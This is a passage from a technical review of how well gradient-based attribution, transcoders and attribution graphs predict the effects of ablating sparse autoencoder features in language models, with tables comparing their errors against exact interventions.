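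That error is large for a step that analysts often treat as harmless. But in the same study, removing LayerNorm left attribution patching's errors about the same on 480 prompts for the IOI task. The researchers concluded that other nonlinearities probably limit the method.

The two results may be consistent because the interventions differ. Zero ablation removes a component and so changes the length of the residual stream vector, while matched resampling swaps in an activation from a closely matched prompt and may hardly change it. If so, the choice between freezing and differentiating matters most for zero ablation, and matters less for matched resampling than the post's results suggest. Nobody has tested this for SAE features in the post's models.

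### Testing the odd tokens

De-embedding also makes predictions that a researcher can check simply by running a prompt. The "it is" feature produced both a pleasant surprise and an apparent failure. Head 0 behaved as expected, and its three highest-scoring tokens were all variants of "it". Head 1's top twenty were all hard to interpret, among them "stitial", "undes" and "consc". On real examples this head contributed slightly through "it" and through punctuation. The researchers put some of these tokens into prompts:

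| Prompt | Feature activation |
|---|---|
| "then it is" | 1.390 |
| "stitial it is" | 1.521 |
| " undes it is" | 1.626 |
| ", it is" | 1.733 |
| "It is" | 1.820 |
| ". It is" | 1.903 |

The two nonsensical tokens, "stitial" and "undes", raised the activation above that of "then it is", as the linear method predicted, though neither raised it as much as a comma did. The correct prediction is better evidence than a sensible-looking list would have been, because nobody would have guessed these tokens. But "then" is the only word they were compared with, and it may activate the feature unusually weakly. Testing a few dozen random tokens in the same position would show whether "stitial" and "undes" stand out.

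The full stop was more puzzling. Adding one before "It is" raised the activation by 0.083, yet the full stop ranked only 9,097th in head 1's de-embedding. The researchers found this surprising, but the two results don't quite contradict each other. Rank 9,097 is in the top fifth of the 48,262 tokens, so the full stop may well have a positive score. Head 1 may also attend to full stops more than to most tokens, which de-embedding ignores, or the effect may come through another head. Adding a token also moves the later tokens along by one position, which may itself change the activation. The result shows that the top of the list is a poor guide to what matters on real text. A common token with a moderate score can matter far more than "stitial", which will rarely if ever appear before "it is".

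The dictionary feature in GELU-2L gave more mixed results. Direct score attribution traced most of the first attention layer's contribution to head 2, which reads the token `':` just before the opening quotation mark. Head 2's attention also falls off steeply for `':` tokens further back, which fits that role. The de-embedding for this head ranked `:"` and `:'` fourth and fifth, below three unrelated tokens. The researchers tried two of these unrelated tokens before a quotation mark. `Î` did not activate the feature, and `))**(` produced an activation of 1.038, against 4.535 for `':`. For the route that also passes through the first MLP, "perhaps" ranked fourth and produced an activation of 0.787.

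Changing a token in the prompt affects every path from that token, and the other paths may cancel the effect predicted for one of them. A failed prompt therefore doesn't prove that the estimate for that path was wrong. Path patching avoids this problem, and the researchers used it for the direct path from the token embedding to the second MLP.

The highest-scoring tokens on that path made no sense, and the quotation mark that the feature fires on ranked 159th. Averaging the gradients from the 100 strongest examples raised the quotation mark only to 87th, below tokens such as "corro" and "VERY". The researchers therefore replaced the quotation mark's embedding with that of "corro" for the second MLP only, while every other component still received the quotation mark's embedding. The feature's activation rose by 0.1079.

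Removing the quotation mark's embedding caused a small rise, where one might have expected a large fall. Apparently the feature doesn't need to receive the current token through the direct path. The first MLP probably passes on most of that information. This would also explain the direct path's strange token list, which seems to describe a path that contributes little on real text.

For "VERY", the researchers moved the embedding gradually instead of replacing it in one step:

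$$x(\alpha) = x_{\text{mid}} + \alpha\,\big(e_{\text{VERY}} - e_{\text{quote}}\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At first the activation rose, as the gradient had predicted, but then it levelled off and fell as the embedding approached that of "VERY". The researchers suspect that this happens because no real inputs lie between two token embeddings. De-embedding scores a token as if the slope stayed constant over the whole distance, so it missed the later fall. "VERY" and "corro" looked equally implausible in the list, and only the patching experiments showed that the score for "VERY" was more misleading.

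## Attribution against ablation between features in larger models

Later studies test gradient estimates on many more features than the five in the 2024 post. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) predict how changing a feature affects the model's output. Li instead predicts how the change affects features in the next layer, which is closer to the question of what makes a feature fire.

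Some of the "larger" models in this section are still small. Guo and colleagues study models with up to 9 billion parameters, but the other two studies rely mainly on Pythia-70M, which has six layers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, in 2025. The two 2026 papers are preprints with no journal or conference listed.

### Scoring features and SAE errors by their effect on the output

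Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features each. They write an activation as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \epsilon$$

where $v_i$ is a feature's decoder direction and $\epsilon$ is the SAE error term, which makes the equation exact. In these SAEs the errors made up 1–15% of the variance.

The inputs come in pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output measure $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching a feature and of patching the error term as

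$$(\nabla_x m \cdot v_i)\,(f_i' - f_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_x m \cdot (\epsilon' - \epsilon)$$

where the primes mark values on the other input. These estimates add up to the estimate for patching the whole activation, because the feature changes and the error change add up to the whole change. Nothing is left out, but the part that falls to $\epsilon$ has no readable meaning.

The study mostly used integrated gradients, an estimate that takes more computation because it averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. This helps in the dead-zone case of the earlier invented feature, where the score rose by 4. The gradient alone didn't predict that rise, while the ten-point average predicts a rise of about 4.6. Components that feed into one another can't share gradient calculations, so the computation also grows with the depth of the model.

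To check the estimates, Marks and colleagues patched features and error terms exactly on 30 sentences of the type "The athlete that the managers like". They found attribution patching "generally quite good", except that it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate. This makes sense because an early change passes through more nonlinearities than a late one. They describe the accuracy only qualitatively, so there is no error rate to compare with later work.

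The check also covers only effects on the output. The method scores an edge between two features by multiplying the gradient of the later feature with respect to the earlier one by the gradient of the output with respect to the later one. The first gradient is a linear attribution from feature to feature, of the kind that would explain why the later feature fires, but the check does not test it separately.

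One application gives some further evidence that the estimates identify features that matter. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. The gradient method picked out 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Setting those 55 to zero raised the classifier's accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% on a balanced test set. Its accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Because this was a real ablation, it shows that the 55 features had a large joint effect. It provides little evidence about the accuracy of any one estimate, because the researchers used the estimates only to decide which features to inspect.

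### How much the circuits depend on error terms

Marks and colleagues also measured circuit faithfulness on held-out sentences, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. They left the earliest layers intact because features there tend to respond to specific words, which differed between the two sets of sentences. On average across four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

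The comparison slightly favours the features, because a feature contributes one number to a circuit while an error term contributes a vector of 512 numbers. The researchers acknowledged this and repeated the test without error terms. Removing the error terms for the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Removing those for the residual stream as well severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be, however many features it included.

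Their measurements of SAE quality suggest why. When they replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction at a single place in the model, the loss on next-token prediction rose by:

| Activation replaced | Increase in loss, across layers |
|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 0.24–0.58 |

A circuit without residual stream errors suffers this kind of damage at several layers at once.

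However, removing only a few features from the model eliminated its performance on the task, even with all the error terms in place. One reading is that the features carry the information about singular and plural, while the error terms carry much of what the rest of the model needs to work normally. If so, ablation can correctly show that a feature is necessary even when the named features are far from sufficient.

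The hand-annotated circuit for agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the explanation a person can read from it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance. This doesn't fit easily with the claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour, although that claim refers to an average over sentence types.

### Predicting ablations in models of up to 9 billion parameters

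Guo and colleagues tested gradient predictions on four models. They used eleven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms, IOI and simple addition, and set aside 1,755 prompts for evaluation. In each model they took one published SAE on the residual stream. They set a single feature to zero at every position except the first, kept the SAE error term, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer, $F$. The gradient prediction for feature $j$ on a prompt is

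$$-\sum_t f_j(t)\; d_j \cdot \nabla_{x_t} F$$

where $f_j(t)$ is the feature's activation at position $t$ and $d_j$ its decoder direction.

They compared it with a prediction from a linear probe, which regresses $F$ on the projection of the last position's activation onto the feature's direction. They calculated the predicted effect by multiplying the probe's slope by the average change that the ablation makes at that position. The probe stands in for the common practice of choosing features by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour. The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign, counting only ablations that had an effect.

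| Model | Layer of the SAE | Features | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 24,576 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 16,384 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 131,072 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 32,768 | 97% | 35% |

The probe gets fewer than half of the signs right, which is worse than guessing, partly because the scoring counts a prediction of zero as wrong. A probe that reads only the last position predicts no effect for a feature that never fires there. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted an effect of zero or nearly zero for about a third of the features studied, even though the gradient predicted a real one. The gap between 91–97% and 17–35% is therefore a poor measure of how much worse probes are at telling positive from negative effects.

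Probes also have the more basic problem that they can't distinguish a coordinate the model uses from one that always matches it. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are equal on every prompt, and the model's output depends only on the second. A regression on the first coordinate will show a perfect relationship with the output, but changing that coordinate alone won't affect the output. The `'t` feature and the "don" before it posed the same difficulty. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the model, observed activations and outputs can't determine the effect of moving an activation in a direction in which the data never vary. Gradients supply the missing information because they describe how the model would respond to such a move.

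An example from Gemma-2-9B makes the difference concrete. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first hardly changed this, while zeroing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results closely. (The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so it shows only that such cases exist.)

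The estimates had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, which makes them useful for knowing whether a feature promotes or suppresses an answer, but an estimate with the right sign could still be several times too large. The steering experiments provide more information about size. When the researchers added a small multiple of a feature's direction to the last position, the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. This mainly confirms that they computed the gradients correctly, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. With a step as large as the feature's maximum observed activation, the predicted sign was still right for nearly all features. At five times that size, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

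When they ablated whole sets of features, the gradient again did better than the probe in all four models. Interactions between the features accounted for more than half of the remaining error only in Gemma-2-9B. In the other three models, at least half came from curvature in the effect of each feature on its own.

The results are good partly because they don't depend on the SAE's own selection rule. Zeroing an active feature subtracts a known vector from the residual stream, and the original model, whose functions are smooth, computes everything after that. This doesn't require working out which SAE features would fire afterwards, whereas explaining a feature in terms of earlier features depends entirely on working that out.

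### A small change can alter which features fire

Li measured what happens when the effect has to pass through a second SAE. In a TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest positive scores, the $k$th largest score, $\theta_k$, acts as a cutoff. A feature's margin is the distance its score $p_j$ would have to move, with all other scores fixed, before the feature enters or leaves the selection:

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1}, 0) & \text{if feature } j \text{ is selected} \\ p_j - \max(\theta_k, 0) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

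It is positive for selected features and negative for the others. Here is an invented example with three features and $k = 2$.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after | Usual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |

Before the intervention, B has a margin of 0.02 and C has a margin of −0.02. Small changes in their scores then swap their order, and both activations jump by about 0.6. An attribution graph normally adds the predicted score changes to the features that were already active and ignores the others. In this example, its predicted activations are badly wrong even though it predicts every score change exactly. Li divides the length of the error by the length of the true change in activations. The usual prediction scores 0.97 on this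 measure, and predicting no change would score 1.

The linear predictor from Li's timings, which Li calls the margin graph, fixes this. It predicts scores for all features, active or not, and reselects from those scores, which gives the right answer in the example.

The swap usually occurs in real SAEs. Li took five public pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers, four on versions of Pythia-70M and one on Pythia-160M, and zeroed each active feature of the earlier SAE in turn at 512 token positions. This changed which features the next SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted on average for 73–84% of the squared length of the change in activations. Their activations typically changed by 6 to 10 times as much as their scores.

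The table gives median errors for three of the pairs, all on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M.

| SAE pair and prediction | Feature removed | Multiplied by 0.5 | Multiplied by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, usual | 0.739 | 0.702 | 0.017 |
| TopK, reselected | 0.121 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| TopK (deduplicated model), usual | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.018 |
| TopK (deduplicated model), reselected | 0.128 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
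| ReLU (deduplicated model), usual | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| ReLU (deduplicated model), reselected | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

(The deduplicated model is a version of Pythia-70M trained on text with duplicates removed.)

If curvature in the model caused the usual graph's error, halving the intervention should cut the relative error by roughly half or more. For the first TopK pair, the error fell only from 0.739 to 0.702, because halving a feature still changed the selection in about two thirds of cases. With reselection, it fell from 0.121 to 0.042, much as one would expect from curvature. Li also proves that reselecting gives exact activations whenever the transformer block between the two SAEs is linear along the intervention. So any error that remains after reselecting comes from the block's own nonlinearity, and most of the usual graph's error comes from treating the selection as fixed.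 An SAE can therefore add more error to an attribution than the model's own nonlinear functions do.

The scores were much easier to predict. In a sample of single-feature ablations on the first pair, 83% fell below a size limit that Li had calibrated on other text. For these, the median relative error of the predicted score changes was 6.4%. This supports the 2024 post's approach of explaining a feature's score, though Li's test crosses a whole block while the post often linearised just one MLP. Li's results also help measure the step from score to activation, which Zhang and Wang had left to future work.

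The ReLU pair did much better because a ReLU activation rises gradually from zero. Removing one earlier feature pushed at least one later feature across zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings made up only 5% of the squared change. The comparison is imperfect because the SAEs come from different libraries and training runs. The ReLU SAE also had about 87 active features per position, compared with the TopK SAE's 16, so removing one of them was probably a smaller intervention. But the jump in TopK activations is a mathematical property of TopK and doesn't depend on training.

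JumpReLU SAEs, including those Guo and colleagues used for Gemma, should fall in between. Their activations also jump at the threshold, but one feature becoming active doesn't force another to become inactive. Li gives the formula for this case but does not measure it.

The silent features with the largest predicted increases almost never fired, because most of them started too far below the cutoff. For the first TopK pair, given the number of features that would enter, ranking by predicted increase alone found under 3% of them, and ranking by margin alone found 43%. Adding the predicted change to each feature's score before ranking found 85%. An attribution graph that stores only active features doesn't contain the numbers needed for these rankings.

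Reselecting did slightly worse than the usual graph (0.670 against 0.631) when Li removed all 16 active features of that pair's earlier SAE at once, because the intervention was too large for a single gradient to approximate. Another test flags which selection predictions are safe. None of the predictions it accepted were wrong, but for complete ablations on this pair it accepted only 7% of the features predicted to be active. The test also needs derivatives at the changed input, and running the block there already gives the true result. Exact recomputation was also faster in most of Li's timings, so the graph seems more useful for explaining why features switch than for predicting whether they do.

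All these tests change a single token position and hold the others fixed, so they miss effects on later tokens through attention. They also cover only one block between SAEs, and only in small models.

The cutoff also causes problems when comparing graphs from two SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Li rewrote the connections among one SAE's active features in terms of the other SAE's features. This reproduced 85% of the connections' squared size when all of the other SAE's features were available, but 47% when only its active ones were. Adding back the 10% of its inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered most of the loss. Two graphs can therefore look quite different because of which features narrowly passed the cutoff, even when the underlying connections are similar.

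### Better predictions of features, worse predictions of the output

One would expect more accurate predictions of the later features to give more accurate predictions of the output. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement with the first TopK pair, using prompts such as "The author near the cabinets". For each intervention at layer 3, Li wrote the predicted feature activations into layer 4, ran the rest of the model, and compared the change in its preference for the correct verb form with the change caused by the real intervention. The results cover 4,893 interventions with a noticeable effect.

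| What Li wrote into layer 4 | Mean error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Usual prediction | 0.146 |
| Usual prediction plus randomly chosen new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Reselected prediction | 0.285 |

Reselecting nearly doubled the error and was worse than doing nothing. Li had decided in advance to count reselecting as a success only if it cut the error by more than a fifth.

The explanation lies in the reconstruction residual, which is Li's name for the SAE error term. In the example with features A, B and C, suppose the decoder directions of B and C are perpendicular and have length 1. Swapping B for C changes the reconstruction by a vector of length

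$$\sqrt{0.60^2 + 0.59^2} \approx 0.84$$

The model's own activation may have moved by only 0.05. Since the activation always equals the reconstruction plus the residual, the residual must have moved by at least 0.79, in roughly the opposite direction to the reconstruction. Writing the new features into the model but keeping the old residual inserts the large change in the reconstruction without the change in the residual that cancels it.

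This also happens on real text. In the public TopK pairs, when an intervention changed which features were selected, the decoded change from features entering and leaving the selection was, by itself, a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the model's actual change. The usual prediction omits these jumps, and the write-back omits the change in the residual that would cancel them, so the two omissions partly compensate for each other.

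When Li wrote in the exact new activations together with the exact new residual, the model reproduced the true effect, as it must. The failure shows that a list of active features describes the model's state incompletely, and that the missing part changes whenever the selection does. It does not show that the usual graph describes the features better. The result comes from a single task and a single pair of SAEs. Li had planned a second task, on repeated sequences, but dropped it because the model preferred the right answer on only 44% of the trial prompts.

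### Following a change through two blocks

The same problem becomes severe when an explanation runs through several layers. Suppose a researcher removes a feature at layer 3 and wants to predict the features at layer 5. One natural method is to predict the features at layer 4, decode them into a change in the residual stream, and pass this change through the next block. Li compared several versions of this method on Pythia-70M with a gradient that runs through both blocks without stopping at the middle SAE.

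| What passes through layer 4 | Median error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Decoded features, usual prediction | 0.884 |
| Decoded features, reselected prediction | 0.999 |
| Decoded features, exact activations | 0.996 |
| Predicted change in the residual stream | 0.053 |
| Exact change in the residual stream | 0.029 |

Even the exact features at layer 4 were almost useless for predicting layer 5, so inaccurate predictions at layer 4 can't be the cause. The features again leave out the change in the residual, which the next block also receives. The gradient through both blocks includes this change, and its error of 0.053 shows that two blocks of this model are still close to linear for these interventions.

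Li advises staying in the residual stream and applying an SAE only at the end. Marks and colleagues already do something similar when they estimate effects on the output. They let gradients bypass each SAE, so the estimate for an early feature is the same as it would be without SAEs in between.

The accurate calculation is less informative, because it measures how strongly the layer 3 feature affects the layer 5 feature but does not identify which layer 4 features carry the effect. Following the arrows from one named feature to the next does identify them, but with these TopK SAEs the arrows alone predict the final change hardly better than assuming no change.

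## What kind of explanation each method gives

The researchers replaced the attention output for the `'t` feature and got a single number, which shows that attention made a difference for one pair of prompts. Learning which tokens and heads were responsible, or whether another pair would give the same result, requires designing and running another intervention.

Linearisation gives a direction, which the researcher can interpret in terms of tokens, heads or earlier features without deciding in advance which of these will matter. This is how researchers found that the Hindi letter ह was a cause of a feature for Python strings. The 2024 post mentions a more serious possible use, with a feature for whether a candidate would do well in a job. Anyone who suspects that the feature depends on race or gender can test this by patching, but tracing the feature backwards might reveal the dependence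 even if no one suspected it.

This advantage is partly a matter of compute. In a small model, patching every token into the direct path is also feasible and could have revealed the same surprising result. But the resulting scores apply to one path in one context. A direction is more general only if it stays roughly the same across inputs, so that it describes the feature and not just one example.

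### Does the direction hold beyond one input?

The 2024 post tested this on the Python dictionary feature in GELU-2L. The researchers took 48 examples spread evenly over the range of feature scores, computed each one's linearised feature vector at the second MLP, and compared every pair of vectors.

| Pair of examples | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Both among the 24 strongest | 0.70 |
| Both among the 24 weakest | 0.31 |
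| One from each group | 0.11 |

For comparison, two random directions in a 512-dimensional space usually have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. So the vectors from strong examples have a lot in common, but any one of them is a poor guide to what would change the score on a weak example.

The similarities rose sharply near the middle of the range, where the feature starts to fire. The SAE's own ReLU can't be the cause, because the researchers differentiated the score as it is before the ReLU is applied. They suspect that inputs on which the feature fires lie in a region of activation space where the MLP behaves much the same way throughout.

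The gradients may also be similar because the strongest examples are mostly the same piece of text, a quotation mark after `':`. Similar inputs activate similar neurons, so they would give similar gradients for almost any feature. Computing the gradients of a few unrelated features on the same 24 inputs would show how much of the 0.70 is specific to this feature, but the post reports no such control. A feature that fires on more varied text might well have a less consistent vector.

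A similarity of 0.70 is high enough to make averaging worthwhile. If the researcher scales each vector to length 1 before averaging, the mean cosine between the individual vectors and their average is about $\sqrt{0.70} \approx 0.84$, so a typical vector is closer to the average than to another example's vector. Roughly 70% of a typical vector's squared length lies along the shared direction, and the rest is particular to the example.

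Averaging changes the token list considerably. For the direct path to the second MLP, the top 200 tokens from a single example and the top 200 from an average over 100 examples had 119 tokens in common (59.5%). Two random lists of that length would share about one token, so the overlap is well above chance, but 81 of the 200 tokens depended on the choice of example. Averaging also did not make the list readable, as the odd tokens near its top have already shown, so a direction can be fairly stable without meaning anything to a person.

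An average can also hide differences. Suppose a feature fires in Python code because of one head and in English prose because of another. The averaged vector includes both causes at half strength and describes neither kind of text well. Dunefsky and colleagues make the related objection that averaging over inputs loses information about how much a connection matters on any one input. It therefore makes sense to look at the pairwise similarities first and, if the vectors fall into groups, to average within each group.

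### Long lists of earlier features

A direction that is hard to interpret using tokens may be easier to interpret using earlier features. For the dictionary feature, the researchers multiplied the linearised vector by the decoder directions of all 16,384 features in the first MLP's SAE. They found 512 features with coefficients more than two standard deviations above the mean, although they had hoped that only a very small number would stand out.

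If ten features accounted for nearly everything, only about ten would lie that far from the mean, so the count of 512 rules out that explanation. But the count is limited evidence of a dense mechanism. A normal distribution would put about 370 of 16,384 values beyond the same threshold, so many of the 512 could be noise.

The top feature on the list, number 81, made sense because it also fires on a quotation mark after `':`, but it often fired strongly where the later feature fired weakly, and vice versa. Another high-ranking feature fires on `="`, which introduces a value in a similar way, and a third fires on a token that the researchers' code displayed as gibberish.

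An earlier feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its activation, which is usually zero. A feature could therefore have hundreds of sizeable connections but only a handful of active causes at a time. The post reports the coefficients but not how many earlier features contributed on real text. Its results do not establish whether the model's connections really are dense or only appear dense because of the SAEs. The post suggests training the SAEs of different layers together to encourage sparse connections.

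### Transcoders separate the input from the weights

The coefficients above have another weakness, which is that they change with the example. For an SAE on an MLP's output, the contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $k$ is

$$f_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot J(x)^\top w_k\big)$$

where $f_i$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction, $w_k$ the later feature's encoder direction, and $J(x)$ the matrix of derivatives of the MLP that lies between them. The product $J(x)^\top w_k$ is the linearised feature vector. Both factors depend on the input, because the slopes of the neurons do.

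A transcoder removes the MLP from between the two features. It has the same form as an SAE, but its encoder reads the MLP's *input* and its decoder predicts the MLP's *output*:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the total activation, which keeps most of the $z_i$ at zero. An earlier transcoder feature writes its decoder direction into the residual stream, and a later one reads the stream with its encoder direction. For two features at the same token position, Dunefsky and colleagues therefore obtain the contribution

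$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\underbrace{(d_i \cdot w_k)}_{\text{depends only on weights}}$$

(This treats the divisor in LayerNorm as a constant, which rescales all contributions at a position by the same factor.)

This partly answers the questions about Polish surnames that a patching experiment left open. In an invented example, a later feature has a bias of −1 and a connection of 0.5 to the Polish surname feature, 0.45 to a feature for English surnames and −0.8 to one for recipes. The weights show that English surnames will activate the later feature nearly as well as Polish ones. They also show when a Polish surname won't be enough, without anyone having to find a text that demonstrates it, such as a recipe by a Polish author. With the Polish feature at 4, the later feature's total input is $0.5 \times 4 - 1 = 1$, so it fires. If the recipe feature is also at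 2, the total drops to −0.6 and the later feature doesn't fire.

Contributions from other token positions pass through attention heads. If head $h$ at token $t$ gives weight $A_{ts}$ to token $s$, feature $i$ at $s$ contributes

$$A_{ts}\; z_i^{(s)}\,\big(w_k \cdot W_{OV}^h\, d_i\big)$$

Again the last factor depends only on weights, though the attention weight still depends on the prompt.

To find the causes of a feature several layers up, Dunefsky and colleagues keep the earlier features that contribute most to it, then repeat the calculation for each of those. The resulting paths form a small graph.

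Transcoder features are of little use unless people can interpret them. In a blind comparison, researchers examined the top-activating texts for 50 random features from a transcoder in layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's inputs. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, and were uncertain about 8 of each. Of the interpretable features, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. This small sample from one layer suggests only that transcoder features are not clearly less interpretable than SAE features.

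A researcher who started with an SAE feature need not abandon it. Since the transcoder's output is a weighted sum of its decoder directions, the score of an SAE feature on that MLP's output is approximately

$$w \cdot \text{MLP}(x) \approx w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

The transcoder features in the same layer then serve as the causes of the SAE feature, again with fixed connections. The explanation should include the part that the transcoder misses, $w \cdot (\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x))$, as an error term.

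### Connections that never matter on real text

A connection that holds for every input may still be irrelevant to the inputs the model receives. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes this problem in cross-layer transcoders and calls it interference. Millions of features read from and write to the same residual stream, so almost every pair has a nonzero connection, including pairs that never fire together. For a feature that promotes the name of a game, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

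One remedy is to weight each connection by how often and how strongly the two features fire together. For an earlier feature with activation $a_i$, a later one with activation $a_j$ and a connection $V_{ij}$ between them, the paper uses

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

where the averages run over a large set of texts. A connection of 0.8 between features that never fire together gets a value of zero. A connection of 0.05 gets a value of 0.5 if the earlier feature averages 10 when the later one is active. The game feature's list became much easier to interpret after this weighting, and the sensible entries near the top of the old list stayed.

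However, the remedy makes the results depend on the data again. Some connections with tiny weights ranked at the top because their features often occur together, and causal methods should discount that kind of correlation. The weighting also handles inhibition badly. If an earlier feature always suppresses a later one, the two never fire together, so the weighted connection drops to zero even though the inhibition is fully effective.

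### Attribution graphs

The main method in *Circuit Tracing* works on one prompt at a time. The paper trains cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and uses them in place of the MLPs. For a given prompt, it then freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model and adds the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms. The resulting model reproduces the original's activations and output on that prompt exactly.

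With everything else frozen, each feature's score is a sum of linear contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, plus a constant. These contributions become the edges of the graph. They explain the score, but converting the score to an activation still involves a threshold, which can cause jumps like those in the TopK SAEs.

In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and these lead to a feature that promotes "DAG". A researcher could confirm each of these steps with an intervention, but would first have to think of them.

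"National" has little influence in the same graph, although the model must detect that the N is already there. The researchers hypothesise that the word matters mainly by changing where the heads attend. The graph cannot show this effect because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

The graphs also need a lot of simplifying before a person can read them. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the behaviour explained, which still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then grouped related features by hand, because no automatic method they tried gave all the groupings they needed. The simplified diagram for "DAG" therefore depends partly on their judgement.

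### Exact for the substitute

Every edge in such a graph is exact for the substitute model, but not necessarily for the original. Without the error terms and the freezing, the substitute built from the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Adding the error terms back makes the outputs agree, but it doesn't make the two models compute them in the same way.

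An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose the neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$ from two attention heads receives equal values of $p$ and $q$ on every text in the training data. A transcoder could learn $\text{ReLU}(2p - 1)$ instead, and its output would match the neuron's on all of those texts, with no error term. When both heads contribute 0.8, a graph built on this transcoder would attribute 1.6 to the first head and nothing to the second. Yet removing the second head from the real model would lower the neuron's value from 0.6 to zero.

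The error terms are also a limitation, because they are constants in the graph, while in the real model a change to an earlier feature may change the gap between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. *Circuit Tracing* compares the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it further away. MLP linearisation has the same limitation. A transcoder gives readable features and fixed connections but adds a new source of error, and only an intervention on the original model can show how large that error is.

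### Perturbing the original model

*Circuit Tracing* reports such interventions for its case studies. Each intervention changed the activations of a group of features, usually to the negative of their original values, to test whether later features and the output changed as the graph implied. The paper describes the results as generally in qualitative agreement with the graph, with some deviations.

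In their arithmetic example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for 36 + 59 and appears to work out the last digit and the rough size of the sum along separate paths. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 left the rough-size path mostly intact but changed the answer from 95 to 98, as one would expect if the model added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

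These perturbations held the attention weights at their original values, as the graph does. They can therefore show that the transcoder approximates the MLPs poorly, but not that freezing attention leaves out something important.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, measured the agreement more systematically, though in image generators rather than language models. These models turn noise into a picture in several steps, and process the image and the prompt text in separate streams, each with its own MLPs. The researchers trained transcoders for both streams. In each graph, they took the 30 most influential features, removed them one at a time from the original model with the attention weights free to respond, and recorded how much the scores of the other 29 changed. They compared the sizes of these changes with the influence the graph predicted, using the Spearman correlation,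 which is 1 if both rank the feature pairs in the same order.

| Model | Stream of the explained features | Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | Image | 51 | 0.676 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Text | 35 | 0.545 |
| FLUX.1 dev | Image | 80 | 0.619 |
| SD3.5-medium | Image | 80 | 0.584 |

For a language model, Mazur and colleagues cite a mean of 0.72 from *Circuit Tracing*, in a related but not identical test.

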